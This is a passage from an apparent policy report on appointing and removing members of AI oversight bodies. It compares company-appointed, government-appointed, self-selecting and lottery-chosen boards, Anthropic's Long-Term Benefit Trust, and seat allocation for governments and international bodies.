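How members vote can depend on who appointed them and who, if anyone, can remove them or refuse to renew their terms. The vote counts so far are based on the assumption that members make up their own minds. The company under oversight, a public official, the sitting members or a nominating committee can appoint members, or a charter can have them chosen by lottery.

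### Appointment by the company

In March 2019 Google named eight outsiders to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Critics also objected to a member who ran a drone company. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, turned down his seat. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

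Google had picked every council member, so an objection to any member was also an objection to Google, and nobody else had the authority to settle the dispute. Members also had no protection, because Google could end the council at any time.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a firmer legal basis. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. That September the company reorganised it as a committee of outside directors under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI restructured in October 2025 on terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under those terms, the committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors and can replace them. The committee can require safety measures and stop a model's release.

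The committee's chair must sit on the foundation's board but not on the company's. At the time of the restructuring, Kolter was the only one of the foundation's eight directors who did not also sit on the company's board. The committee's independence from the company therefore depended on a foundation board made up almost entirely of company directors.

OpenAI's history also shows that a formal power of removal can fail in practice. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, as it was entitled to do. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within days he was back and most of the directors were gone. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, argues that protecting the board is not enough, because it depends on employees for information. At the time, OpenAI's leadership chose the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which decided which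 risks to report to the board. These members rotated every year and had no protection against removal. Caputo wanted the board to ratify their appointments and the company to fund safety staff with money set aside independently of its growth. These measures seem at least as important as the choice of directors, given the evidence from company boards that outsiders do badly when information is hard to get.

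Many developers promise less than OpenAI does. A December 2025 review of twelve developers' safety frameworks, which explain how they will handle dangerous capabilities, found that only three provide for a risk committee at board level. The real number could be higher, because a company may have a committee that its framework doesn't mention. By October 2026 Anthropic's board had a safety and risk committee with two members, the chief executive of Novartis and a former Trump White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The White House Accord would give every signatory a similar committee if they keep to it.

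### Appointment by public officials

When government officials appoint a board's members, the company being overseen doesn't choose them, but an election can lead to a change in membership. The SEC appoints the five members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation that inspects the auditors of listed American companies. In June 2021, less than five months after a new president took office, the SEC removed the board's chairman and announced it would seek candidates for all five seats.

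Congress used to limit this kind of turnover on federal commissions by allowing *removal only for cause*, which requires whoever wants to remove a member to show one of a few listed reasons. Disagreement with the member's decisions is not one of them. For the Federal Trade Commission, the reasons were "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that protection in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

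In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the commission, including Rebecca Slaughter, without claiming that they had done any of these things. Thomas writes that since the ruling in the case that followed, *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one agency over another as supervisor. Staggered terms and party-balance rules are also much less effective, because a president can remove the other party's members and leave their seats empty. If Congress set up a federal licensing council for AI as an ordinary commission, the president could remove its members at will too. The ruling would not apply to a state council, because it concerns the president's powers and each state has its own rules on removal.

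Thomas would instead rely on a private nonprofit board, which would make members harder to remove but leave their decisions open to presidential influence. The president would still control the supervisor, which could veto candidates, reject the board's rules and punish the organization for failing to enforce them. Under existing securities law, the SEC can remove a director of a self-regulatory organization such as FINRA for serious misconduct, after a hearing. Thomas wants only the board to be able to remove members, so Congress would have to depart from the FINRA model here.

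### Boards that choose their own members

A company can choose a board's first members and then give up that power, as Meta did with its Oversight Board. In 2020 the company, then named Facebook, picked four co-chairs: two American law professors, a former official for free expression in the Americas, and a former prime minister of Denmark. The co-chairs and the company then chose the other 16 founding members. After that, under the board's charter, a board committee searched for new members and a group of trustees formally appointed them. Meta could still suggest candidates, as could anyone else.

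Members can serve up to three terms of three years each. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content. This separation is useful because it keeps misconduct from being judged by the company or by colleagues who lost a vote to the member.

The board also needs money that does not depend on Meta's approval of its decisions. *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* (Carozza) announces that the company will fund the board through 2028. The money goes into an irrevocable trust, so Meta can't take it back after a ruling it dislikes. But Meta decides whether to add more, and its leverage will presumably grow as the end of 2028 approaches. A developer copying this arrangement could reduce the problem by committing each new payment several years before the last one runs out.

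Two of the board's members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), recommend much of this design to AI companies in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. They call for irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, and an oversight body that controls its own membership, draws members from many regions, and makes its decisions public. The board returned to the subject in an open letter of 1 October, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026).

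Yoshino and Lemos have an obvious stake in the model, though they call it a work in progress. They report that, by the board's count, Meta has fully or partly adopted about 75% of more than 300 recommendations. This is weak evidence for the appointment rules, since Meta may have adopted changes that were easy to make or that it already planned. The board's binding decisions also concern whether a post stays up, and an AI developer might be much less willing to accept an outsider's decision on an AI model worth billions of dollars.

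A board that controls its own membership is protected from the company, but nobody outside the board can correct a series of bad appointments, and the board may keep choosing similar people indefinitely.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also choose their own successors, but they elect company directors rather than decide cases. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the arrangement as the company's lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic created a special class of shares, Class T, that only the trust holds. At first these shares let the trust elect one of the company's five directors. The number was to rise to two and then three, a majority, as time passed or the company raised more money.

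Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Class T directors are to form a majority of the board. Class T shares have no economic rights and generally no vote beyond electing these directors. Through a separate company, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Ordinary shareholders have one vote per share.

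NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive. The trust would have to elect directors willing to do so, replacing the current ones if they refused.

Published accounts differ on whether Anthropic's trust appoints a majority of the company's board. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust appoints four of the seven directors and that the founders in effect control the other three. But HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten Associated Press story, reports that the trust appoints only three directors outright. The trust also nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal. The founders will probably control that committee, and The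 Standard reports that Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the company's president, will sit on it.

Both accounts could be true, because a director the trust nominates still counts as a Class T director. According to the registration papers, the trust only "generally" has the power to elect and remove these directors, which leaves room for an exception. If the second account is right, the trust and the founders can each be sure of three votes, and the deciding vote belongs to someone acceptable to both.

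According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the chief executive broke ties on the board before the listing. One of the trust's four seats on the seven-seat board had been vacant since a director resigned in May. If the seat stayed empty and the tie-breaking rule survived the listing, a 3–3 split would leave the decision to the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

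The trust has five seats of its own. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes rules meant to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists the members after the October appointment:

| Trustee | Background |
|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
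| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve; joined in July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist; joined in October 2026 |
| Vacant | Open since August 2026 |

None of the four became known for work in AI safety, although Anthropic lists that field first when it describes the trustees' expertise. They may well be good judges of people, which is most of what electing directors requires. But they would need advice to tell whether a candidate understood the technical risks.

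The fifth seat has been empty since Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Anthropic (2026) had announced his appointment as a trustee only in January. A rule against owning shares while in office does not address the possibility that a trustee will later want a job at the company. Requiring trustees to wait a year or two after leaving the trust before joining the company would address it better, though it would discourage a few candidates.

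Trustees serve one-year terms. Morley and colleagues say this ensures that their peers reassess them often, while Yoshino and Lemos consider it a weakness. Short terms are most dangerous when the people being overseen decide on renewals. Here the other trustees decide, though they must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments. A trustee who fell out with the others could also lose their seat within a year without anyone having to give a reason. Terms of three or four years would still allow reassessment and would make it safer for trustees to disagree with the majority.

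Shareholders can also override the trust. In the original design, a supermajority of them could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required share was to grow over time. Morley and colleagues call this a "failsafe" against the trustees. The trust's internal rules were still secret in October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report. In loops's reading, the company's certificate of incorporation did not let shareholders alone override the trust, so any such power had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

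Since the listing, dissolving the trust has required the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR. Any one founder can therefore prevent it, and outside investors can't do it alone. The trust has much less protection against the founders. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trustees in a dispute over, for example, whether to delay a model for more tests. The founders would need no allies if their 50.1% counted towards the shareholder majority, but Tallarita's mention of employees suggests that it does not.

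### Nominating committees and double approval

A nominating committee decides which candidates the voters can consider, and it has more power when it proposes fewer of them. If it proposes one name per seat rather than three, the voters can only accept or reject that person.

Thomas proposes that a committee with an independent majority send candidates to the full board. Under his double-approval rule, each candidate would then need a majority of the industry governors and a separate majority of the sitting independents.

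The rule favours candidates in the middle. Suppose the governors rate candidates from 0 to 10 by how strict they would be with developers. The industry governors will accept anyone rated up to 6 and the independents anyone rated 4 or higher, so a candidate rated 5 is acceptable to both. If the independents insist on at least 7 after a serious accident, and the industry governors' limit is still 6, nobody can be appointed, however many names the committee sends. Deadlock is most likely when the two groups disagree most about the danger.

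A deadlock over appointments would favor industry. Thomas presents double approval as a way to choose independents, while developers would elect the industry governors separately. If three independents' terms ended without agreement on successors, the board would go from 12 independents and 10 industry governors to 9 and 10, giving industry a majority. Thomas does not say how a deadlock would end.

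One remedy is to let outgoing members stay until their successors take office. This keeps the seats filled, but the side that likes the outgoing member has no reason to compromise. The supervisor could instead fill the seat after, say, 90 days. That would give a politically controlled agency the power to appoint, which Thomas wants to avoid, and whichever side expected a friendly choice would wait. Drawing lots among the committee's nominees after 90 days seems safer. Neither side could know whom it would get, so both would have some reason to agree on a candidate they could tolerate.

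Double approval can't produce the first independent members, because there are no sitting independent members to vote. Thomas would have the statute name them or set up a selection committee of industry, supervisor, civil-society and political representatives. Naming a dozen people in a statute would make the choice public, but members of Congress might trade nominations for votes on other parts of the bill. A selection committee avoids that, but its votes would have to be divided among the four groups. If they were divided equally, industry would have a quarter. The planned Standards Authority would not be created by statute, so its three founders would presumably pick the first members unless they agreed to let someone else do it.

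### Staggered terms and removal

Under *staggered terms*, members' terms end in different years, so nobody can replace the whole board at once. Thomas wants terms longer than a president's four years, and the exact length makes a considerable difference. The table assumes 12 independent seats and no early departures.

| Length of term | Seats that open each year | Seats that open in four years |
|---|---|---|
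| 4 years | 3 | 12 |
| 6 years | 2 | 8 |
| 8 years | 1 or 2 | 6 |
| 12 years | 1 | 4 |

With six-year terms, two thirds of the independent seats would still open during a four-year presidential term. Limiting that to half would require eight-year terms. The Federal Reserve, which Caputo offers as a model, has seven governors with staggered 14-year terms, so only two terms normally expire in four years, though resignations usually create more openings.

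Long terms are a particular problem in AI because members' technical knowledge can quickly become outdated. A member finishing an eight-year term in December 2026 would have joined in 2018, two years before GPT-3. The charter could address this by requiring recent technical experience for some seats and shortening their terms. Staggered terms also make it as slow to fix a bad board as to take over a good one.

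The Standard reports that Anthropic plans to stagger its directors' terms once most of the co-founders have gone and their special voting share no longer exists. The board would then divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms. With seven directors, two or three seats would come up for election each year, so replacing a majority would take at least two annual elections.

None of this helps members who can be removed at will. Thomas sets no voting threshold for removal by the board and doesn't require cause. If a simple majority of sitting members were enough, a board of 12 independents and ten industry governors could remove an unusually strict independent with 12 votes, ten from a united industry group and two from other independents. Removing a second independent would take 11 of 21 votes, so industry would need only one independent's support, and removing a third would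 take 11 of 20. If all three seats stayed empty, industry would hold a majority, with ten of the remaining 19 seats.

Requiring cause makes this harder, as long as someone other than the accusers decides whether there was cause. If the independent members alone judged their colleagues, they might protect one who had leaked secrets or stopped attending. A small outside panel could find the facts, as the trustees do for Meta's Oversight Board, and a majority of the other independent members could then decide whether to remove the member.

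### Choosing members by lottery

Members chosen by lottery don't owe their seats to anyone and have no one to please to get a second term. Governments already use lotteries to choose members of citizens' assemblies, temporary panels of ordinary people who study a policy question. The method would suit seats for the general public on an AI board, or the citizen panels that Sahoo and Chhawacharia propose for medium-risk uses.

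Organisers usually write to thousands of random households and ask for volunteers. The volunteers tend to be better educated than the population and to differ from it in other ways, so the organisers set quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and education. If every volunteer had the same chance of being selected, the panel would usually miss the quotas, so some volunteers must have a better chance than others. The selection method determines how much their chances differ.

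Flanigan and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, published in Nature, devised an algorithm that keeps the chances as equal as the quotas allow. It doesn't pick people one at a time. It builds a list of complete panels that each meet every quota, gives each panel a probability, and then draws one of them. A volunteer's chance of selection is the total probability of the panels that include that person:

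$$\pi_i=\sum_{P\,\ni\, i} p_P$$

Here $p_P$ is the probability of drawing panel $P$, and the sum covers every panel that contains volunteer $i$. The algorithm sets these probabilities to make the lowest $\pi_i$ in the pool as high as possible. It then makes the second lowest as high as possible without reducing the lowest, and so on. A large pool has too many valid panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few and repeatedly searches for another that would improve the result. It stops when no such panel exists.

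For example, a board has two public seats and wants one man and one woman, one with technical training and one without. Twenty people volunteer. To meet both quotas, the board must pair a technical woman with a non-technical man, which it can do in nine ways, or a non-technical woman with a technical man, which it can do in 25.

| Volunteers | Number | Each one's chance if every valid pair is equally likely | Each one's chance under the algorithm |
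|---|---|---|---|
| Technical women | 1 | 26% | 64% |
| Non-technical women | 5 | 15% | 7% |
| Technical men | 5 | 15% | 7% |
| Non-technical men | 9 | 3% | 7% |

Drawing any valid pair at random gives each non-technical man only a 3% chance of selection. The algorithm draws the first kind of pair nine times out of 14, which raises his chance to 7% and gives 19 of the 20 volunteers the same chance. The one technical woman's chance rises much more, but only because no non-technical man can serve without her. Using data from real assemblies, Flanigan and colleagues found that a commonly used older method gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection, and that their own method raised the lowest chances considerably.

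The algorithm does not determine which quotas to use, so whoever writes them keeps some influence over the result. It also treats what volunteers report about themselves as true, which gives people a reason to lie about belonging to a scarce group.

Choosing an AI board's independent experts by lottery would be more radical. It would prevent an appointer from filling every seat with qualified people who think the dangers are exaggerated. If 30% of a large pool of experts held that view and the board drew 12 of them at random, they would get seven or more seats only about 4% of the time, whereas an appointer could give them all 12. But someone would have to decide who was expert enough to enter the pool, and a developer that couldn't choose the members would have good reason to try to influence that decision.

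## Seats for governments and foreign developers

A charter can also reserve a seat for whoever holds a certain public office, such as the head of a federal testing centre. The board then has no say over who fills the seat, which passes to each new officeholder. Foreign developers and governments also have an interest in who sits on the board, because the developers may have to obey its rules and the governments have to decide whether to trust its findings.

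### What officials would bring to a domestic board

Governments have information that companies lack. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal AI law, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews, lists classified intelligence, expertise in defending against cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats, secure computing facilities, and the ability to coordinate with other countries as things no private company can replicate. An official who knew from intelligence reports that a terrorist group was trying to misuse AI models could get the board to test for that misuse, which independent members working from public information might never think to do.

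But the other members may not be able to check what the official tells them. Khan notes that applying the government's knowledge to model testing would require clearances, data-sharing arrangements and interagency cooperation that do not yet exist in usable form. Until they do, an official could ask the other members to block a model for reasons most of them are not allowed to hear.

The government could also share what it knows without having a seat. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) proposes a small group inside the intelligence community that would use classified information to improve the design of tests but would not write them. The results would come in three tiers: public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of what the model can do. The paper calls for these tiers to be in place from the first day, because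 national security restrictions tend to expand when they are left undefined.

Officials' legal authority is another argument for giving them seats, but they can use it without a vote on the board. Under Thomas's plan, the supervisor can already reject any rule the board adopts. An official from the supervisor who sat on the board could save time by warning colleagues early that a draft would fail. But if that official had voted for the rule, the supervisor would be reviewing its own work. Some agencies also have less authority than their names suggest. In OpenAI's blueprint, the federal testing centre would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release a model if the centre missed its deadline.

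The blueprint also says that democratic governments must ultimately decide the rules, and voters can punish a government that decides badly. But an official's presence does not by itself make a board accountable. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) discusses the restrictions that officials imposed on Anthropic and OpenAI in June. It cites two legal scholars, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rulemaking. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency. Agencies usually have to publish draft rules, take comments and defend their reasons in court, whereas an official who votes in a private board's closed meeting may not have to do any of this.

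### The risk of control by whoever holds office

The main argument against seats for government officials is that their holders would have to please the president. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, applies the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* to three proposals for regulating AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a new cabinet agency, Senator John Thune wants an office that could block a model's release, and the Treasury wants a body modelled on FINRA. Gadinis objects that under each plan, the president could dismiss at will the official who is ultimately in charge. He says the Treasury's body would report to a Treasury official, while Thomas and Nguyen and colleagues say it would report to the SEC. His objection applies either way.

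Elections would not reliably solve this problem. Democrats will control Congress next year, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), but the same president will choose and dismiss the officials who would sit on a board.

Even a few official seats could greatly affect a board's decisions, for example if a charter adds them to a board of 12 independents and ten industry members where each group votes as a bloc and a simple majority decides.

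| Official seats | Votes needed | Who can pass a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 23 | Independents alone |
| 2 | 13 of 24 | Independents with industry or the officials |
| 3 | 13 of 25 | Any two of the three groups |

If each group votes as a bloc, a single government official never changes the outcome, but three officials have as much voting power as the independents, who hold four times as many seats. An administration that wanted weak rules could then have its officials vote with industry and outvote all the independents. After the next election, a new administration could reverse those decisions by having its officials vote with the independents. In practice, the independents would not always vote together, so even one or two officials would sometimes decide a close vote.

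Gadinis would keep officials off the board and let them block only appointments. His model is international accounting. In 1973 the profession's own organisations set up a standards committee in London, which he says was a club for its first quarter century. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the committee gave way to a board whose members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms, and took their salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators, including the SEC and the European Commission, has had a veto over who sits on the board "and nothing else". More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards. (Strictly, the regulators approve the foundation's trustees, who then choose the board, so they are one step further away than Gadinis suggests.)

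This is a good precedent for keeping officials out of the voting, but a weaker one for keeping government at a distance. Gadinis himself says the accountants' club reformed because a regulator refused to accept its work. The planned Standards Authority does not need any regulator's recognition. Accounting boards also rarely need classified information, and they rely on governments to make companies follow their standards. Gadinis wants auditors to check that AI developers follow a written standard, but someone would still need the power to act when a developer failed the audit.

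Thomas would also give officials a veto over appointments, but a single agency controlled by the president would hold it. In accounting, regulators from several governments share the approval power, so no single president controls it. An American body could get some of the same protection from state officials, whom the president cannot dismiss. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a federal authority to license AI companies, with a bipartisan council of state attorneys general in a purely advisory role, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Her plan is a framework, not yet a bill.

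### A body made up of officials

Only government officials lead the White House task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the reported charter names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

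Other members come from agencies including the National Security Agency and the health department, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian report based on a copy of the charter that Politico obtained. The two outsiders are Condoleezza Rice, who advises on national security, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, who advises on technology. Trump said the task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies, but this outreach does not give them seats.

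A body like this can act quickly. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). Clayton and the national cyber director will run a working group on the White House Accord. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Participants discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg.

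The task force has 120 days, which would end on 12 February 2027 if the count began with that meeting. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to N1, Wiles may extend its work or move its functions to another agency. This is a sensible way to prepare advice for a president but would be a poor design for an oversight board. A member who disagreed with the White House could lose the job, and Wiles could let the body lapse.

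### Foreign developers and allied governments

Thomas would bind foreign developers to the American rules without giving them a vote. He would enforce those rules through the companies that sell access to models. Cloud providers and resellers could not offer a closed foreign model unless the self-regulatory organization had certified its American version. He concedes that determined users would still get around the ban.

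He gives two main reasons for denying foreign developers a vote. Foreign nationals can't get the security clearances needed for sensitive cyber and biological testing, and Congress would not let a Chinese company vote on American safety rules or test the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. He adds that foreign companies already list their shares on American exchanges under rules they did not help write.

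The political argument is convincing for Chinese companies but less so for a Canadian developer such as Cohere, which Congress might treat differently. The clearance argument doesn't fully support Thomas's conclusion either. Under his proposal, staff would handle testing, so a foreign developer's representative on the board could vote on a rule about incident reports without seeing a classified test. Foreign-owned defence contractors already do classified work in the United States through subsidiaries whose managers are cleared American citizens, and a charter could require the same arrangement for a foreign developer.

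The charter would also have to define "foreign". Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent company, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis is British. A test based on ownership would let Google vote, while one based on a representative's nationality could keep Hassabis from casting that vote. It seems better to base membership on ownership and use clearances only to decide who may attend a particular discussion.

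By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues want to reserve seats for allied governments and public interest organisations. They expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to distrust an industry-funded American body, and the public to distrust one that tests for what companies and security agencies fear while ignoring jobs, privacy and inequality. They think certification trusted abroad would help American models compete with cheaper foreign ones.

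These two proposals could be combined, since an allied government is not a developer, but each needs further support. Thomas has not shown that foreign developers could get a fair hearing without a vote, perhaps through a right to comment on drafts and appeal decisions. Without a fair hearing, American developers could write rules that burden their foreign rivals more than themselves, and other governments might retaliate. Nguyen and colleagues have not shown that a seat would lead allied governments to accept the results. The EU has its own law and AI Office, and one vote on an American board might not persuade it to give up its own tests.

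One way to find out would be to ask those governments, before fixing the seats, which tests they would stop repeating in return for a vote. If they would repeat all of them anyway, the seats might still improve the board's decisions but would not save developers any testing. Thomas's long-term alternative, taken from Google's white paper, is reciprocity, in which each country would test its own companies' models and recognise the others' approvals. This would not require foreign seats, but each government would have to trust tests that another country's officials ran on that country's own companies.

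Giving allied governments seats would also raise the number of votes needed for a majority. If the EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan each had one vote alongside 12 independents and ten industry members, a decision would need 14 of 26 votes. The independents could no longer pass anything alone, while industry and the four allies together would have exactly 14 votes. Allied governments don't work for the developers, but some want to attract data centres or promote a national AI company, so counting them as independent would be a mistake. The charter would have to add three more independents to let them pass decisions alone again, with 15 of 29 votes.

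Nguyen and colleagues do not expect seats alone to solve the problem of trust. They propose that neutral sources fund the writing of safety specifications, that industry pay for shared testing equipment, and that the testing be done by institutions such as RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. They would also protect funding for assessments of privacy and other rights. That funding might do more for public trust than a single public interest seat, whose holder could be outvoted when requesting such an assessment.

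### How the EU and the United Nations divide seats

International bodies have to decide whether to seat members as country representatives or as experts. The EU's AI Act puts the two in separate bodies. Country representatives sit on the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which has one member from each of the 27 member states and helps coordinate how they apply the law. The European Data Protection Supervisor attends as an observer, and the European Commission's AI Office attends without a vote.

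Equal votes on the EU's AI Board favour small countries. The 14 smallest member states could form a simple majority with about 12% of the EU's population, while Germany, with almost a fifth of the population, has one vote in 27. Larger countries can tolerate this more easily because the Board mainly advises and coordinates, and does not license models.

The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports that members endorsed new rules under which they will elect a chair for two years. Ireland chaired the meeting, on 18 November 2026, because it held the presidency of the Council of the EU, which rotates every six months. Rotation gives every government a turn, regardless of how much it knows about AI. An election lets members choose someone capable and gives that person time to learn the job, but a small country could wait much longer for its turn.

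The AI Act's scientific panel advises the AI Office and can alert it to risks from general-purpose models. The Commission chooses its members for their expertise and their independence from AI developers. The panel's 2025 rules allow up to 60 experts, with no more than three from any one EU country. The country limit stops one country's universities from dominating the panel, but it could exclude a country's fourth-best expert in favour of someone weaker from elsewhere. Businesses and civil society groups have a separate advisory forum.

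The United Nations also has a scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. The secretary-general recommends all 40 after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly, where every country has one vote, appoints them. Under the founding resolution, membership should be balanced by region and gender, but no region has a fixed number of seats. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.

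Under the nationality limit, the panel's 40 members must come from at least 20 countries, and Americans and Chinese together can fill at most four seats. The limit is based on citizenship, not workplace, so an Indian researcher at an American company would not count as American. The affiliation limit applies to each employer separately, so eight developers with two employees each could still supply 16 members, or 40% of the panel. A charter meant to limit industry influence would also need a cap on developers' employees as a group.

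### OpenAI's proposal and the choice of a voting rule

Neither the EU panel nor the UN panel can order a developer to stop. OpenAI has suggested a body that might do more, but has not suggested how it would vote. In May 2026 the company backed a global organisation led by the United States, with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relied on Bloomberg. The body would reportedly work on safety benchmarks for advanced models, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk deployments.

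That account leaves out which other governments would join, whether companies would have seats, and what "led" means. Leading could mean supplying the chair, having the most votes, or holding a veto. If the United States and China were the only members and an American chair could break ties, the United States would win every vote. If ten American allies joined and each country had one vote, China could lose 11 to 1. China would have little reason to accept either arrangement for binding decisions. It might accept a body in which both countries had vetoes, but then each could block a finding against its own developers.

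To compare the main options, suppose the hypothetical developers A, C and D are in country X, which has 74% of the industry's computing power. B is in country Y, which has 21%, and E is in country Z, which has 5%. Another 37 countries without a developer also join, making 40 governments in total.

| Rule | What a decision needs | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 21 of 40 countries | Nobody |
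| Regional council of 20 seats | 11 of 20 seats | Nobody |
| Votes by computing power, 51% needed | X | X |
| Votes by computing power, 75% needed | X and either Y or Z | X |
| Votes by computing power, 80% needed | X and Y | X or Y |
| 21 countries and 75% of computing power | X, either Y or Z, and 19 others | X |

Under one state, one vote, people in countries that build no models have a say over models that could harm them. But the 37 countries without developers could adopt a rule that X, Y and Z all opposed. They would then have trouble enforcing it, because the companies, engineers and probably many of the computers would be in X, Y and Z.

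Dividing seats among regional groups keeps a council small while giving every part of the world some seats. The UN Human Rights Council divides its 47 seats this way: 13 each for Africa and the Asia-Pacific, eight for Latin America and the Caribbean, seven for Western Europe and other states, and six for Eastern Europe. On an AI council with these groups, the United States would compete with Britain, France and Canada for the same few seats, and China would compete with Japan, South Korea and India. A leading AI country could lose its election and have no vote. The International Atomic Energy Agency avoids this by combining regional elections with seats for countries advanced in nuclear technology.

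Weighting votes by capability, much as the International Monetary Fund weights them by economic size, gives the most votes to the governments that can enforce a decision. But it also gives the most control to the country that most needs oversight, which is the same problem as giving developer A the most industry seats. Voting power again depends on the threshold. Y and Z have equal power when a decision needs 75% of the votes, but Z has none when it needs 80%. Founders would also have to decide whether a data centre counts towards the country where it is located or the country whose models it runs.

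The UN panel's approach, with a tighter limit on industry employees, seems the best of these for scientific findings, since a finding should not depend on how many computers a country owns. Choosing a system for binding rules is harder. Requiring a double majority of countries and computing power would at least stop X from imposing rules on everyone else, though X could still block any rule. X could probably also block rules under the other systems by refusing to let inspectors into its data centres.

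## Fixed shares compared with flexible mandates

Founders allocate seats to suit the industry as it is at the time, and some of those companies, governments and experts may no longer matter within a few years. Under a *fixed share*, the charter gives a named party or category a set number or proportion of seats, which only an amendment can change. Under a *flexible mandate*, the charter states the board's purposes, its members' qualifications and a procedure by which someone periodically sets the number of seats or chooses who holds them.

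Most charters mix the two, since founders can fix one feature of a board and leave the rest open.

| What the charter fixes | Example | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Named holders | A permanent seat for each founding company | The person each company sends |
| Categories | One seat for an academic, one for a labour representative | Everyone who fills them |
| Numbers | 12 independent members and ten from industry | Which people and companies hold the seats |
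| A formula | Industry seats in proportion to computing power | How many seats each developer gets |

### What each side gets right

Developers are more likely to accept a bargain if the others can't take back their side of it. Suppose developer E, the smallest of the five in the running example, must spend $30 million on security and testing to join a multi-developer body. A seat saves it $10 million a year, because E can argue down rules that only larger companies can afford. A seat guaranteed for five years is worth $50 million, so E joins. But if the other members can reallocate seats every year, and E sees a one in three chance each year of losing its seat permanently, it can expect to keep the seat for only 2.6 of the five years. E stays out because that is worth only $26 million.

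Fixed shares also help groups that would lose an open contest. A consumer organisation has less money than a developer and no models it can threaten to take elsewhere, so a reserved seat may be the only kind it ever gets. Fixed shares also limit the discretion of whoever makes the appointments. An official who must find a labour representative and an academic has fewer ways to fill a board with friends than one who may choose any "qualified person", although people in the same category can hold very different views.

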